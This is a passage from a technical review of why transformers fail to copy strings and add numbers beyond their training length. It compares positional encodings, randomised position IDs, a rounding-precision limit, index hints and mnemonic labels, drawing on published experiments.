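Perhaps these models fail only because they rarely saw such strings in training. Guo and colleagues tested this by training six-layer models on strings of 1 to 2,000 letters, of which 80% were made of single-letter blocks, 10% used one letter throughout and only 10% were random. They then tested the models at length 1,993, which is still inside the training range. These are average exact-match accuracies over three seeds, with the end marker included:

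| Encoding | Random letters | Blocks of about 101 letters | One letter throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 75.0% | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| RoPE | 97.2% | 80.9% | 25.7% |
| ALiBi | 99.7% | 92.7% | 12.2% |
| Hard-ALiBi | 100.0% | 21.5% | 5.6% |
| Sinusoidal APE | 96.9% | 0.7% | 2.8% |

Every encoding has its highest accuracy on random letters, although these made up only a tenth of the training data. The gap is widest for Hard-ALiBi, the encoding that reached 1,000 letters in the earlier experiment, which copies random strings perfectly but hardly any single-letter strings correctly. About 15% of random strings of this length contain a repeated five-letter stretch, so this model must have used more than a five-letter comparison.

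Scores are low on strings of a single repeated letter because the models have trouble stopping at the right point. Block strings are easier for models with RoPE and ALiBi, probably because each change of letter helps the model keep its place. It then has to keep track of perhaps a few hundred letters at a time rather than all 1,993.

Guo and colleagues give a reason why copying a single repeated letter is so hard. RoPE and ALiBi change how much weight each token receives, but the source tokens all have the same value before the first layer of attention, so moving weight from one "a" to another leaves the average unchanged. Positional information can enter only through the weight given to the few tokens that differ, the markers. The two-layer construction by Wen and colleagues is designed to use these weights, with two fixed tokens before each string, but training did not produce anything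 as reliable here. A later section covers an encoding that avoids the problem by rotating the values themselves.

RoPE's score on single-letter strings has a standard deviation of 37 percentage points across three seeds, which would fit one run near 68% and two near 5%. So RoPE may sometimes learn to stop, and the average may not be close to any run's score. Guo and colleagues also began to wind down the training of these five models once the loss had levelled off. On copying tasks, a long plateau can come before a sudden improvement, as it did for their value-rotation model, so longer training might have helped some of the five.

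### When one more letter changes nothing

Rounding imposes a limit on some encodings that no amount of training could remove. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so a running total can become too large for a small addition to change it. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is common in training, can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 therefore rounds back to 256, and the total stays there however many more 1s the computer adds. In general, a format with p bits has at most 2^p different values, so repeatedly adding the same number must stop changing the total after at most 2^p additions, unless the total overflows.

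An attention head computes totals of this kind when it adds up its weights and weighted values. Suppose a model has to copy a string of L a's and has written k of them so far. At the latest a, a head that adds from left to right goes through three stretches of text:

1. the source, the markers and the first few copied a's, whose contribution does not depend on k;
2. the long middle of the copy, where every a makes an identical contribution;
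3. the last few a's, which are always at the same distances from the current one.

Adding another a only lengthens the middle stretch. Once that stretch is long enough, the totals have stopped changing by the time the head reaches its end, so the head returns the same vector for k letters and for k + 1. The a's late in the copy therefore enter the next layer with identical vectors, and the same argument applies there. Guo and colleagues prove that a model's predictions stop changing once the run of a's reaches this length:

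```
threshold = sum over layers of (n + 2^p)
```

Here n is the distance beyond which the position term in that layer's scores stays constant, which is 0 for NoPE.

Suppose L − 1 is at least as large as the threshold. The correct next token is another a after L − 1 copied letters and the end marker after L, but the model makes the same prediction in both cases. It therefore either makes a mistake before completing the copy, or completes it and keeps writing a's until the context is full. Making the model wider does not help, because the threshold depends only on depth, precision and the position term.

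The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The token vectors contain no positional information. Position enters only through a term in the attention score that depends on distance and becomes constant beyond some distance.
- Each head adds its terms one by one from left to right and rounds after every addition.
- The arithmetic is deterministic, no number overflows, and the model always writes its most probable token.
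- The threshold is small compared with the context length that the model is built for.

NoPE satisfies the first condition, and so does Hard-ALiBi if its windows are not too long. ALiBi's penalty is meant to keep growing with distance, so whether the theorem applies depends on how a program computes it. The theorem applies if the program adds the slope to the previous penalty, because rounding eventually stops the growth, but not if it multiplies the slope by the distance. The theorem also does not cover RoPE, sinusoidal APE or learned APE.

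In exact arithmetic, the start marker's share of attention would keep shrinking with every letter, so a NoPE model could in principle still count, but rounding removes that signal. C-RASP also cannot express copying of arbitrary strings, but the argument for this is different and concerns how much information can pass from the source to the copy.

The guaranteed threshold can be very high for realistic models. For NoPE with six layers, it is 1,536 letters at 8 bits but 393,216 at 16 bits. The trained models in the table used 16-bit arithmetic and failed at 1,993 letters, so the theorem does not explain those failures. Totals can stop changing long before the guaranteed point, as the example with 256 shows, but many real systems delay this by adding numbers in parallel blocks and keeping the running total at higher precision. Guo and colleagues computed ALiBi's penalty by multiplication in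 their experiments, so its failure, like those of RoPE and sinusoidal APE, needs another explanation. The commercial models' overruns resemble the endless repetition that the theorem predicts, but whether the argument extends to other ways of adding is an open question.

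## Removing or randomising positions

Two remedies for failures on longer strings require no knowledge of the task. One is to omit the positional encoding (NoPE). The other is to keep an encoding but give tokens random position IDs during training, so that the model has already trained on the IDs used in longer strings.

### How a NoPE model recovers position

The causal mask alone can give a model each token's position. In the construction by Kazemnejad and colleagues described earlier, an attention head outputs 1/t at position t, and the feed-forward network converts this into t. At position 4, for example, the head outputs 0.25, which the feed-forward network converts into 4.

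Their first theorem is that the first layer of a NoPE model can recover every absolute position in this way. The second is that all later layers can turn these positions into distances. If part of the query at position t is (1, −t), and the matching part of the key at position i is (i, 1), these parts contribute

```
(1, −t) · (i, 1) = i − t
```

to the score. Looking back from position 8 to position 4 gives −4. This is ALiBi's penalty with a slope of 1, and the remaining entries of the query and key supply a content term as usual. The first layer can also write other functions of the position. With sines and cosines, for example, the score could rise and fall with distance as it does in RoPE.

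Neither theorem guarantees anything about longer inputs, because the feed-forward network has to learn to convert 1/t back to t. In the proof, this network's output is piecewise linear. If it were exact up to position 40 and then continued its last segment, it would output 59.5 for position 80 and 77 for position 800, and it would never exceed 79.

NoPE also needs at least two layers. A single layer cannot detect the order of the tokens before the last one, so it makes the same prediction after `a c d b >` as after `d b a c >`, although the first copy should start with a and the second with d. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) prove this limit in *Position Coupling* for every task where input order matters. For addition, they calculate that such a model can get at most 6.2% of three-digit sums and 0.13% of five-digit sums right.

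### The benchmark in which NoPE did best

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared NoPE with sinusoidal APE, the T5 bias, ALiBi and RoPE on ten tasks. The tasks form three groups: copying and reversal; six reasoning tasks, including addition, sorting and parity; and SCAN and a similar dataset of string-editing commands. For each task, they trained 12-layer models with about 107 million parameters from scratch, using three seeds per encoding. The generated tasks had 100,000 training examples each.

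At the trained lengths, almost every model was close to perfect. On longer inputs, NoPE and the T5 bias had the best average ranks in all three groups, ALiBi was in the middle, and RoPE and APE did poorly. NoPE also takes less compute than the T5 bias, which can make a model almost twice as slow as one with APE.

An average rank shows which encoding did better but not by how much. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo, 2026) repeated the copying test with a similar model and the same training length of 20. Its NoPE model copied only about 20% of the strings correctly at length 30, so the best of several encodings can still fail on most strings at 1.5 times the training length.

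Kazemnejad and colleagues also had models write out their working, which for addition meant listing the current digits, their sum, the carry and the digits still to be added. This helped on addition with every encoding but on none of the other tasks, and NoPE and the T5 bias were again the best. Attention heads in models with these two encodings divided their attention between nearby and distant tokens. That probably suits addition, because the carry is in the latest step of the working and the original digits are far back in the question. Models with ALiBi attended mostly to nearby tokens, while those with RoPE and APE spread their attention more evenly over all distances.

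By one measure, trained NoPE models attend more like models with the T5 bias than like models with any other encoding. However, the measure compares only the most similar pair of heads in each layer, so the two kinds of model may still work differently overall.

In a follow-up, Kazemnejad and colleagues trained three models with 1.3 billion parameters on computer code, in contexts of 1,024 tokens. They then measured perplexity on the last tokens of each test file while varying how much of the preceding code the model could read. These are the results for files of 2,750 to 3,000 tokens:

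| Encoding | 1,024 tokens | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,600 | 1,800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 41 | 152 |
| ALiBi | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 14 | 43 |
| RoPE | 2.6 | 3.3 | 156 | 507 | 675 | 677 |

NoPE still benefits from extra context at 1,400 tokens, where RoPE's performance has already collapsed. The limit for NoPE and ALiBi is described as about 1,800 tokens, but based on the numbers it seems to be between 1,400 and 1,600. In a preliminary test, fine-tuning the three models on the benchmark tasks gave identical results because their inputs were much shorter than 1,024 tokens.

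### How spreading attention limits NoPE

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding*, found a similar limit. Their 1.1-billion-parameter NoPE language model, trained at a length of 2,048 tokens, handled about 2,400 tokens, or 20% more. A matching RoPE model handled about 10% more. They describe NoPE's success on the earlier benchmark, from length 20 to 40, as "extremely weak" length generalisation.

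They looked for the cause in the attention weights, because the other parts of a NoPE model treat a token the same way wherever it stands. For each head they measured the entropy of the weights, which is zero when one token gets all the weight and highest when all tokens get equal weight. The average entropy began to rise steeply at almost the same length as the perplexity did.

Longer inputs dilute attention, but multiplying the scores by a constant greater than 1 can counteract this. Suppose the right token scores 8 points more than each of the others. It gets 59% of the weight among 2,048 tokens, but only 42% among 4,096. Multiplying all scores by 1.2 widens the gap to 9.6 points and raises the token's weight among 4,096 tokens to 78%.

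Wang and colleagues tried this on their trained model. They first used one factor for all heads, then a separate factor for each of the 704 heads. Here is the perplexity on a collection of books, with the RoPE variant YaRN for comparison:

| Model | 2K tokens | 4K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE, unchanged | 14.6 | 327 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| NoPE, scores × 1.2 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 514 | over 1,000 |
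| NoPE, scores × 1.8 | 30.4 | 42.4 | 69 | 199 |
| NoPE, one factor per head, tuned at 8K | 15.7 | 15.3 | 21.1 | 722 |
| RoPE with YaRN, no further training | 14.5 | 14.5 | 15.0 | 17.1 |

Multiplying NoPE's attention scores by 1.2 doubles its usable length, which is good evidence that the spreading of attention over more tokens causes much of the failure. Larger factors extend the length further but make predictions on short texts worse. Using a separate factor for each attention head reduces this harm, but the model learns these factors from long texts, so this is no longer strictly length generalisation. Even then, NoPE performs worse than RoPE with YaRN. Scaling the scores did not extend the range of the RoPE model, so its failure must have some other main cause.

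Another test required the model to find a five-digit number hidden in a long irrelevant text. The unchanged NoPE model did well at twice its training length, although its perplexity on books was very high at that length, while RoPE failed as soon as the text exceeded its training length. Content matching can retrieve a short, distinctive string like this. Wang and colleagues did not test scaling on copying whole strings. Multiplying a head's scores by a positive factor never changes which token scores highest, so scaling can sharpen attention on the right token only if the head already favours it.

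### NoPE on digit strings and addition

Cho and colleagues trained six-layer NoPE models to copy and reverse strings of 1 to 40 digits, then tested them on lengths up to 300. On both tasks, the models failed as soon as the strings were longer than in training. NoPE also generalised poorly on addition after training on numbers of up to 30 digits, even though the models wrote the answer starting with the units digit and the numbers were padded to equal length with leading zeros.

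The copying result is worse than the one Jelassi and colleagues report, in which NoPE models lost accuracy only gradually on random letters. These models had twice as many layers, and a 26-letter alphabet produces fewer repeats than ten digits, which makes content matching easier. The scoring may also matter, because Jelassi and colleagues do not count the end marker. Cho and colleagues report the median of four runs, which would hide a single success. On binary addition, none of the nine encodings in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, including NoPE, stayed accurate on much larger inputs.

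NoPE also had trouble learning at all in the narrow models tested in *Distance generalization in transformers*. On long runs of a single letter, rounding eventually removes NoPE's only cue to position.

### Drawing IDs from a longer range

Randomisation keeps the encoding and changes the IDs. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, trained on lengths up to 40 and tested on lengths from 41 to 500. Each training step goes as follows:

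1. Choose a length n between 1 and 40 at random.
2. Draw n different IDs at random from the range 1 to 2,048.
3. Sort the IDs and assign them to the tokens in ascending order.

Five tokens might get the IDs 211, 640, 655, 1,302 and 1,987. Sinusoidal APE, learned APE and RoPE use these numbers in place of the real positions, and relative encodings use the differences between them. Testing follows the same procedure. When the IDs were not sorted, the accuracy of sinusoidal APE at duplicating a string fell from 72.4% to 52.8%, the same as for a model with no positional information.

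Unlike the models in most copying studies, these have no causal mask and fill in the whole answer at once, in empty slots after the question. Without a causal mask, none of them is equivalent to NoPE. The number of slots reveals the length of the answer, so the models don't have to predict where it ends. Guessing scores 50%, so the accuracies are per symbol, not per string.

| Encoding | Duplicating: normal IDs | Duplicating: random IDs | Reversal: normal IDs | Reversal: random IDs | Binary addition: normal IDs | Binary addition: random IDs |
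|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative, from the model Transformer-XL | 51.7% | 75.1% | 58.3% | 95.1% | 54.3% | 64.5% |
| Sinusoidal APE | 50.7% | 72.4% | 50.6% | 75.6% | 49.8% | 64.4% |
| RoPE | 50.9% | 68.9% | 51.9% | 69.9% | 50.4% | 60.2% |
| ALiBi | 51.3% | 68.9% | 62.3% | 77.1% | 51.4% | 56.2% |
| Learned APE | 50.8% | 53.0% | 50.7% | 52.9% | 49.8% | 61.7% |

Random IDs help in every row, but the scores overstate the method's typical performance because each is the best of 30 runs, from ten seeds and three learning rates. On reversal, the best run scored 95.1%, while the mean over seeds at the best learning rate was 77.1%. A score of 75% on duplicating is halfway between guessing and a perfect score. A model could reach it by making no errors up to about length 270 and guessing after that, or by getting a quarter of the symbols wrong at every length.

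Random IDs save a lot of computing time. On one of the other tasks, a model with random IDs and a training length of 40 reached 90% accuracy about 35 times faster than a model trained on lengths up to 500.

The range of IDs limits input length, because it must contain at least as many IDs as the longest test input has tokens. Ruoss and colleagues got similar results with ranges from 1,024 to 8,192 on the two tasks they checked. Spacing is also a difficulty, because the model has seen every ID in training but never so many of them so close together. With 2,048 IDs, the IDs of neighbouring tokens differ by an average of 50 in an input of 40 tokens, but by only 4 in an input of 500.

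### Random starting IDs

A simpler method keeps the IDs consecutive and randomises only the first one. Nine tokens might get the IDs 37 to 45 in one training example and 112 to 120 in the next. Over many examples, this trains every position vector up to a chosen maximum, much like the shifted contexts that Zhou, Bradley and colleagues use. The random shift doesn't affect a purely relative encoding, because adding the same number to every ID leaves all distances unchanged.

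Cho and colleagues tested learned APE with random starting IDs alongside NoPE. The random-start APE also failed just past the training length of 40 on copying and reversing digit strings, and it generalised poorly on addition. Copying a string of 41 digits requires the model to look back 41 tokens, which no training string required. Training had covered every position, so untrained position vectors cannot explain the failures.

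### Random Float Sampling

With whole-number IDs, someone has to choose the longest possible input before training. Shimizu and colleagues avoid this with Random Float Sampling, which uses fractional IDs from a fixed range. For a training string of n tokens, they draw n random numbers between 0 and 1, sort them and multiply them by 1,000. In testing, the IDs are evenly spaced:

```
ID of token i = 1000 × (2i − 1) / (2 × max(n_train, n_test))
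```

Here n_train is the training length and n_test is the length of the test input. If n_train is 40, a test input of 40 tokens gets IDs from 12.5 to 987.5 in steps of 25. An input of 80 tokens gets IDs from 6.25 to 993.75 in steps of 12.5. An input of 10 tokens keeps the spacing of 25 and uses only the IDs up to 237.5, because spreading them over the whole range would produce unusually large gaps.

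When 40 training tokens get random position IDs, about 40% of neighbouring tokens have IDs less than 12.5 apart, which is the average spacing at twice the training length. At ten times the training length, the average spacing is 2.5, and only about 10% of neighbours in training are that close. Inputs of these lengths still fit within the range of IDs, but the longer they are, the less common their spacing was in training, which may be one reason why accuracy still falls as inputs grow.

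On copying, with a training length of 20, sinusoidal APE with random fractional IDs was about 80% accurate at length 40, while NoPE was about 20% accurate at length 30. RoPE with the same IDs averaged 83.7% over the unseen lengths and made no errors in copying a single word repeated up to 40 times. Reversal also improved. On addition, squeezing the normal IDs of a long input into the trained range worked slightly better than random IDs. ALiBi benefited less, and NoPE remained ahead of it on reversal, addition and copying a repeated word.

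Shimizu and colleagues also found that models with random whole-number IDs often failed to reach high accuracy even at the trained lengths. However, they trained all their models for 40,000 steps, while Ruoss and colleagues used 2 million. The comparison shows that fractional IDs are quicker to learn, but it doesn't show whether they would still be better after long training.

The spacing of the test IDs has to match the training distribution. When the training IDs came from a bell-shaped distribution and the test IDs were still evenly spaced, accuracy on longer strings fell from 83.7% to zero. Spacing the test IDs to fit the same bell shape brought it back to 81.9%. The size of the range hardly affected accuracy, which was 83.4% for a range of 10 and 83.6% for a range of 100,000.

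When a model writes its answer one token at a time and the text grows longer than n_train, each new token changes the IDs that the formula gives to all the earlier ones. The program must either recompute those IDs at every step or know the final length in advance. If it uses the final length, the spacing between IDs could reveal when the answer should end, so anyone testing whether such a model stops correctly should check which length the program uses.

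### The offset remains

Randomising positions removes the problem of untrained vectors in learned APE, as *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* notes. Yet in the table above, learned APE with random IDs did hardly better than guessing on duplication and reversal. Its vectors were probably not undertrained, since each ID would have occurred in roughly 20,000 or more training steps.

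The offset in copying still grows with the length of the string. Random starting IDs do not change this. Neither do random subsets, which also make the differences between IDs irregular. For example, a source of three tokens might have the IDs 2, 7 and 9, followed by a separator with the ID 12 and the first two copied tokens with the IDs 15 and 16. The model must always look back three tokens, but the differences between the IDs are 10, 8 and 7, so it cannot use a single ID difference even within one string.

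However, random subsets keep the average difference in ID between a source token and its copy nearly constant across lengths. Suppose n source tokens are followed directly by n slots for the copy, with IDs between 1 and 2,048. The IDs of a slot and its source token differ by about 1,000 on average for n = 20 and about 1,024 for n = 500. In any one string, the difference typically varies from this average by the equivalent of 3 tokens for n = 20 and 11 tokens for n = 500. An attention head can therefore use distance to get close to the right token, but the model needs order or content to identify it exactly. This may partly explain why random subsets produced partial success and random starting IDs produced none, though the two experiments also used different kinds of model.

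Random IDs don't prevent attention from spreading in long inputs either, as Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge. Shimizu and colleagues suggest combining their method with a version of softmax that counteracts this.

### When to try each remedy

NoPE is a sensible first test for a decoder-only model with several layers, because it only requires removing the positional encoding and adds no computation. It is most promising when the strings are varied enough for the model to match tokens by content and are not much longer than those in training. It is a poor choice for very small models, long runs of one symbol, and addition. If a trained NoPE model gets worse on longer inputs, multiplying its attention scores by about 1.2 is a quick way to check whether the cause is attention spreading over too many tokens.

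Random starting IDs are worth using whenever a model uses learned APE and some positions would otherwise go untrained. They are mainly a precaution that rules out untrained positions as the cause if the model still fails. Random subsets, preferably combined with a relative encoding, suit cases where the maximum input length is known in advance and there is enough computing power for long training. Random Float Sampling is better when the maximum length is unknown or computing power for training is limited. The evidence for it on copying only covers lengths up to 40, twice the training length, in models with about 100 million parameters.

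None of these methods has produced reliable copying of arbitrary strings far beyond the training length. When the experimenter knows which tokens correspond, building that knowledge into the input or the position IDs works much better.

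## Index hints and the format of the data

The simplest way to show a transformer which tokens correspond is to change the text rather than the model. Most studies of this approach use addition, because the usual way of writing numbers is badly suited to a model that writes from left to right.

### Reversed answers and zero-padding

A model that writes a sum from left to right has to work out each carry before it reaches the columns that produce it. To do this, it has to find the nearest column to the right whose digits do not sum to 9. There is a carry if that column sums to 10 or more. In 381 + 619, the columns sum to 9, 9 and 10, so the first digit of the answer depends on the last column.

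Writing the units first removes the search. Let a and b be the digits of the column that the model has just finished, and s the answer digit it wrote there. The carry into the next column is

```
carry = 1   if a + b ≥ 10, or if a + b = 9 and s = 0
carry = 0   otherwise
```

When a + b = 9, the answer digit shows whether a carry came in, because it is 9 without one and 0 with one. The model therefore needs only two columns at a time, however long the chain of carries is. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues use this rule in their RASP-L program for reversed addition. Their models also learned reversed addition faster than addition in the usual digit order.

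Some studies reverse only the answer and others reverse all three numbers, which changes how far back the needed digits are. With only the answer reversed, the offsets grow at every step, as shown earlier. With everything reversed and N digits in each number, the digit needed from the first number is always 2N + 1 tokens back and the digit needed from the second is always N tokens back. Addition then has the same difficulty as copying, because the offsets are constant within a sum but change with N.

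Zero-padding makes both numbers equally long and gives the answer one extra digit, so 653 + 49 = 702 becomes 653 + 049 = 0702. Without padding, the offsets depend on the lengths of two different numbers, and the shorter number runs out of digits first. Padding also makes the length of the answer independent of whether there is a final carry.

Cho and colleagues tested these formats on models with position coupling, the method covered in the next section. One-layer models generalised almost perfectly when the numbers were padded and either the answer or all the numbers were reversed. Padding also helped when the numbers were in the usual order, though accuracy then fell slightly at the trained lengths. Six-layer models did better than one-layer models when the numbers were unpadded or unreversed, but slightly worse when they were both padded and reversed.

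### Index hints

Reversal and padding simplify the arithmetic, but the model still has to find the right digits. Index hints are labels that mark which digits belong together. Cho and colleagues illustrate them with 653 + 49 = 702, which becomes

```
a0b6c5d3 + a0b0c4d9 = a0b7c0d2
```

Each letter is a separate token, and the same letter stands before the digits of the same column in all three numbers. With the answer reversed, the model writes `d2c0b7a0`, one column at a time:

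| Hint written | Digits after that hint | Their sum | Carry | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 3 and 9 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| c | 5 and 4 | 9 | 1, because 3 + 9 ≥ 10 | 0 |
| b | 6 and 0 | 6 | 1, because 5 + 4 = 9 and the model wrote 0 | 7 |
| a | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once the model has written the hint d, it looks for earlier d's and reads the digits after them, as an induction head does. It now matches by content instead of position, so the distance to the digits no longer matters. In the RASP-L program, each digit of the second number first finds the matching digit in the first number and stores their sum, so the answer needs only one lookup per column. The hints also show where to stop, because a is the first hint in the question.

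The same method would remove the ambiguity in copying a repeated string. With hints, `a b a b` becomes `p a q b r a s b`. After copying `p a q b`, the model writes `r`, which occurs only once in the source, and copies the `a` after it. It stops after the letter that follows `s`, the last hint.

The hints have to vary between training examples. If every number started with the hint a, training on 40-digit numbers would never include the hints needed for 50 digits, just as it would never train the later position vectors in learned APE. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues therefore start each example's hints at a random place in a longer ordered list, which trains every hint and teaches the model their order.

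With index hints, the models generalised to 50-digit sums of random numbers, whether the answer's digits were in the usual order or reversed. On 50-digit sums with the longest possible carry chains, most of the 20 runs with reversed answers were perfect once the training length exceeded 40. Models using the usual order needed special training data for these sums. Models with RoPE generalised less well than those with learned APE.

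Cho and colleagues wrote their own version of the method because the original code was not available, and trained it on numbers of up to 30 digits. They tried both NoPE and learned APE with random starting IDs. Both encodings worked better with hints than without, but the models did not generalise reliably beyond 50 digits and failed completely from 70 digits onwards. One-layer models could hardly learn even the training sums. A likely reason is that a hint and its digit are separate tokens, so one layer has to link them before another can look up the digit.

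### From 40 digits to 100

Zhou, Alon and colleagues combined hints with three other methods and reached 100 digits after training on numbers of up to 40. Their recipe reverses all the numbers, adds index hints, draws random position IDs from a longer range, and uses a relative encoding called FIRE, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. FIRE adds a learned term to the attention score:

```
score(t, i) = q_t · k_i + f( ψ(t − i) / ψ(max(L, t)) ),   where ψ(x) = log(cx + 1)
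```

Here f is a small neural network, and c and L are learned numbers. For t above L, the formula compares the distance t − i with the longest distance available at position t. With c = 1, looking halfway back gives a fraction of 0.85 at position 100 and 0.90 at position 1,000. The fraction never exceeds 1, so f does not receive larger numbers on longer inputs than it did in training.

The models had six layers and 25 million parameters. They trained on 30 million sums with lengths drawn uniformly from 1 to 40, and the hints came from an ordered list of 102 symbols. In the best of ten runs, accuracy was above 98% at 100 digits. Replacing or removing one part of the recipe at a time had these effects:

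| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| RoPE, NoPE or KerpleLog instead of FIRE | Even the best runs lose accuracy visibly beyond 60 digits |
| No index hints | No encoding generalises, and FIRE and NoPE do poorly even at 40 digits |
| Usual order instead of reversed | Every encoding does worse, and FIRE declines beyond 60 digits |
| Normal position IDs instead of random ones | FIRE does substantially worse |

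Random IDs helped FIRE but made KerpleLog, an encoding whose penalty grows with the logarithm of the distance between tokens, much worse. Inserting extra tokens at random places between the digits, another way to vary positions, slightly helped RoPE and KerpleLog but hurt FIRE and NoPE. Each method therefore has to be tested with the encoding that will be used. The ranking of encodings also differs from that of Kazemnejad and colleagues, who found NoPE among the best on tasks without hints.

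Without index hints, models trained on 10-digit sums often added digits next to the correct ones when given 11-digit numbers. Zhou, Alon and colleagues then put each pair of digits side by side in the question, so that the model only had to find the right pair. This didn't help, because the mistakes moved to neighbouring places in the answer. Errors were about equally common with and without carries, so carries were not the main difficulty. With the full recipe, models using FIRE made no systematic errors, but models with other encodings often failed to locate the start or end of the sum and stopped too early.

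The length reached grew faster than the training length:

| Training length | Approximate length reached | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 digits | 1.0 |
| 20 digits | 25 digits | 1.25 |
| 30 digits | 45 digits | 1.5 |
| 40 digits | 100 digits | 2.5 |

The last ratio could be an underestimate, because testing stopped at 100 digits. Testing could not have gone much further with only 102 hints, since a 100-digit sum has 101 columns, including the one for a final carry.

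### Why the recipe is unreliable

As described earlier, results differed widely between runs. Some of the ten runs with the full recipe had almost zero accuracy at 100 digits, even though all ten had reached nearly zero training loss after 10,000 of the 50,000 steps. When Zhou, Alon and colleagues combined three sets of initial weights with five orderings of the data, some initial weights gave good results with nearly every ordering. They compare these weights to lucky tickets, since nobody knows how to recognise them before training.

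Larger models were no more reliable. A model with 5 million parameters reached 80% accuracy at 100 digits, better than one with 268 million. Stronger weight decay slightly improved the chance that a run would generalise well, while a dropout rate of 0.2 (randomly switching off a fifth of the network's activations during training) severely reduced generalisation.

The training loss therefore can't identify a good run, so finding one requires training several models and testing them on longer sums. That is easy for addition, where a program can generate any number of correct answers, but not for tasks whose longer examples are hard or impossible to obtain. Choosing a run this way also uses information about longer inputs, so the chosen model needs to be tested again on sums that weren't used to choose it.

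### Random words as labels

Ebrahimi, Panchal and Memisevic (2024), in *Your Context Is Not an Array*, used similar labels to test an explanation of why language models fail on longer inputs. They propose that models pretrained on ordinary text learn to look up tokens by content, and fail on algorithmic tasks because these require looking up tokens by index.

Their main task is running parity. After each bit, the model writes 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even, so the answer for 1 0 1 0 0 1 is 1 1 0 0 0 1. Each step needs only the previous answer and the next bit. The previous answer is always the last token. The next bit is as many tokens back as the string is long, as in copying, which makes running parity closer to copying than addition is.

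Ebrahimi and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained models with 350 to 560 million parameters, which used ALiBi, RoPE and learned APE respectively. They trained the models on 10 to 20 bits and tested them on up to 60. In the main experiments, the ALiBi model generalised hardly better with the ordinary format than when asked for the final parity directly. But it generalised perfectly when a program placed each bit just before its answer. Both formats required the same arithmetic, so the model failed with the ordinary format because it had trouble finding the right bit.

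They then put a random word, called a mnemonic, before each bit and the same word before the corresponding answer. Every example used a new selection of words, with no repeats. The ALiBi model again generalised perfectly to 60 bits, and did almost equally well whether it wrote the words itself or a program inserted them. Random words have no fixed order, so a model that writes them must copy their sequence from the question, and transformers are good at copying distinct tokens.

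Four variations test what the words contribute, and none of them generalised:

- **The same symbol before every bit.** Extra tokens give a model more room for computation, but that room alone is not enough.
- **Different random words in the question and the answer.** Making each bit's surroundings unique does not help if the words don't match.
- **Ten colour names in a repeating cycle.** After ten bits the labels recur, and the lookup is ambiguous in the same way as in a repeated string.
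- **The numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on.** Training covers labels only up to 20, so longer inputs need labels that the model has never used.

Mnemonics also keep the correct bit among the input tokens that most influence each answer throughout a 40-bit input. Without them, this holds only up to about the 20th answer, where the training lengths end. A label before every second or third bit works almost as well as one before every bit, but the benefit fades once labels are more than five bits apart.

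These experiments are good evidence that the lookup is the obstacle, but weaker evidence that pretraining on text causes it, because models trained from scratch also fail on longer strings. Mnemonics did not help when the same models started from random weights, even with twice as much training. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that using mnemonics depends on a skill learned in pretraining, that of reading the token next to the one just found. Yet Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained models from scratch that learned to use index hints. Their hints came from a short ordered list and their training included very short examples, either of which may have made the lookup easier to learn.

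The lookup also depends partly on the labels used in training. Accuracy fell when the labels were words in training and numbers in testing. Ebrahimi and colleagues present mnemonics as a way to diagnose the problem, not as a practical remedy.

### Signposts and a growing set of labels

Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, generalise index hints to signpost tokens and build on the C-RASP theory described earlier to give a theoretical reason why such labels help. With a fixed set of tokens, the theory's limit on copying repeated strings holds even if the model writes out its working first, because that working cannot restore information already lost between the source and the copy.

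A unique label for each position removes this restriction, because an attention head can then pick out a single source token. Kraus and colleagues use an extension, C\*-RASP, whose programs can check whether two labels are equal or a small fixed number of steps apart, but cannot identify the labels themselves. A rule that works with labels 1 to 30 therefore also works with labels 1 to 3,000. They prove that, with unlimited labels and the right kind of intermediate steps, the idealised learner can generalise on anything a Turing machine can compute. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. In the proof, each cell of the tape has its own label.

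Labels alone are not enough when values change. If the working mentions a cell several times, the model needs the latest value, but no C-RASP program can find a last occurrence. Kraus and colleagues therefore record each change with its old and new values, such as "0 to 1", so that the model can find the current value by counting the changes into and out of each value.

They tested these formats on models with 25 million parameters and learned APE, with a training length of 30 and test lengths up to 60. Models evaluated true-or-false formulas markedly better with signposts. When the model had to track the order of five objects through a series of rearrangements, signposts extended its range to 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes helped further. For parity, models that recorded changes generalised to twice the training length without signposts. The results come from the three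 best seeds, chosen on a validation set that included longer inputs, so a typical run may do worse.

The number of labels has to grow with the length of the input. With only 100 labels, a string of 101 symbols must use one twice. Kraus and colleagues point out that a real model has a fixed context window, so N/2 labels are enough for a context of N tokens. A million-token context still needs half a million labels, and training has to cover all of them. They do this by starting the labels at a random place in each example. Labels made of several digits would need fewer symbols, but the model would have to write and compare several tokens for each label.

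### What hints cost

Index hints double the length of the input. Cho and colleagues estimate that this can require up to four times the training time and memory, because attention compares every token with every earlier one. Judging by the mnemonics, spacing labels further apart would reduce both, but the model would then have to count a few places from the nearest label.

The model also has to write the hints correctly. The answer to a 100-digit sum has 101 digits and an end marker, so adding a hint for each digit raises the number of tokens from 102 to 203. At 99.9% accuracy per token, with independent errors, the chance of a perfect answer falls from 90% to 82%. A wrong hint may do more damage than a wrong digit, since it sends the next lookup to the wrong column. In practice the loss of accuracy can be small, as it was for the models that wrote their own mnemonics.

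Index hints come from a list chosen before training, and the length of that list limits how many positions they can mark. Position coupling avoids the extra tokens by putting the same information into the position IDs, but it also has a maximum length.

### Is a hinted task still the same task?

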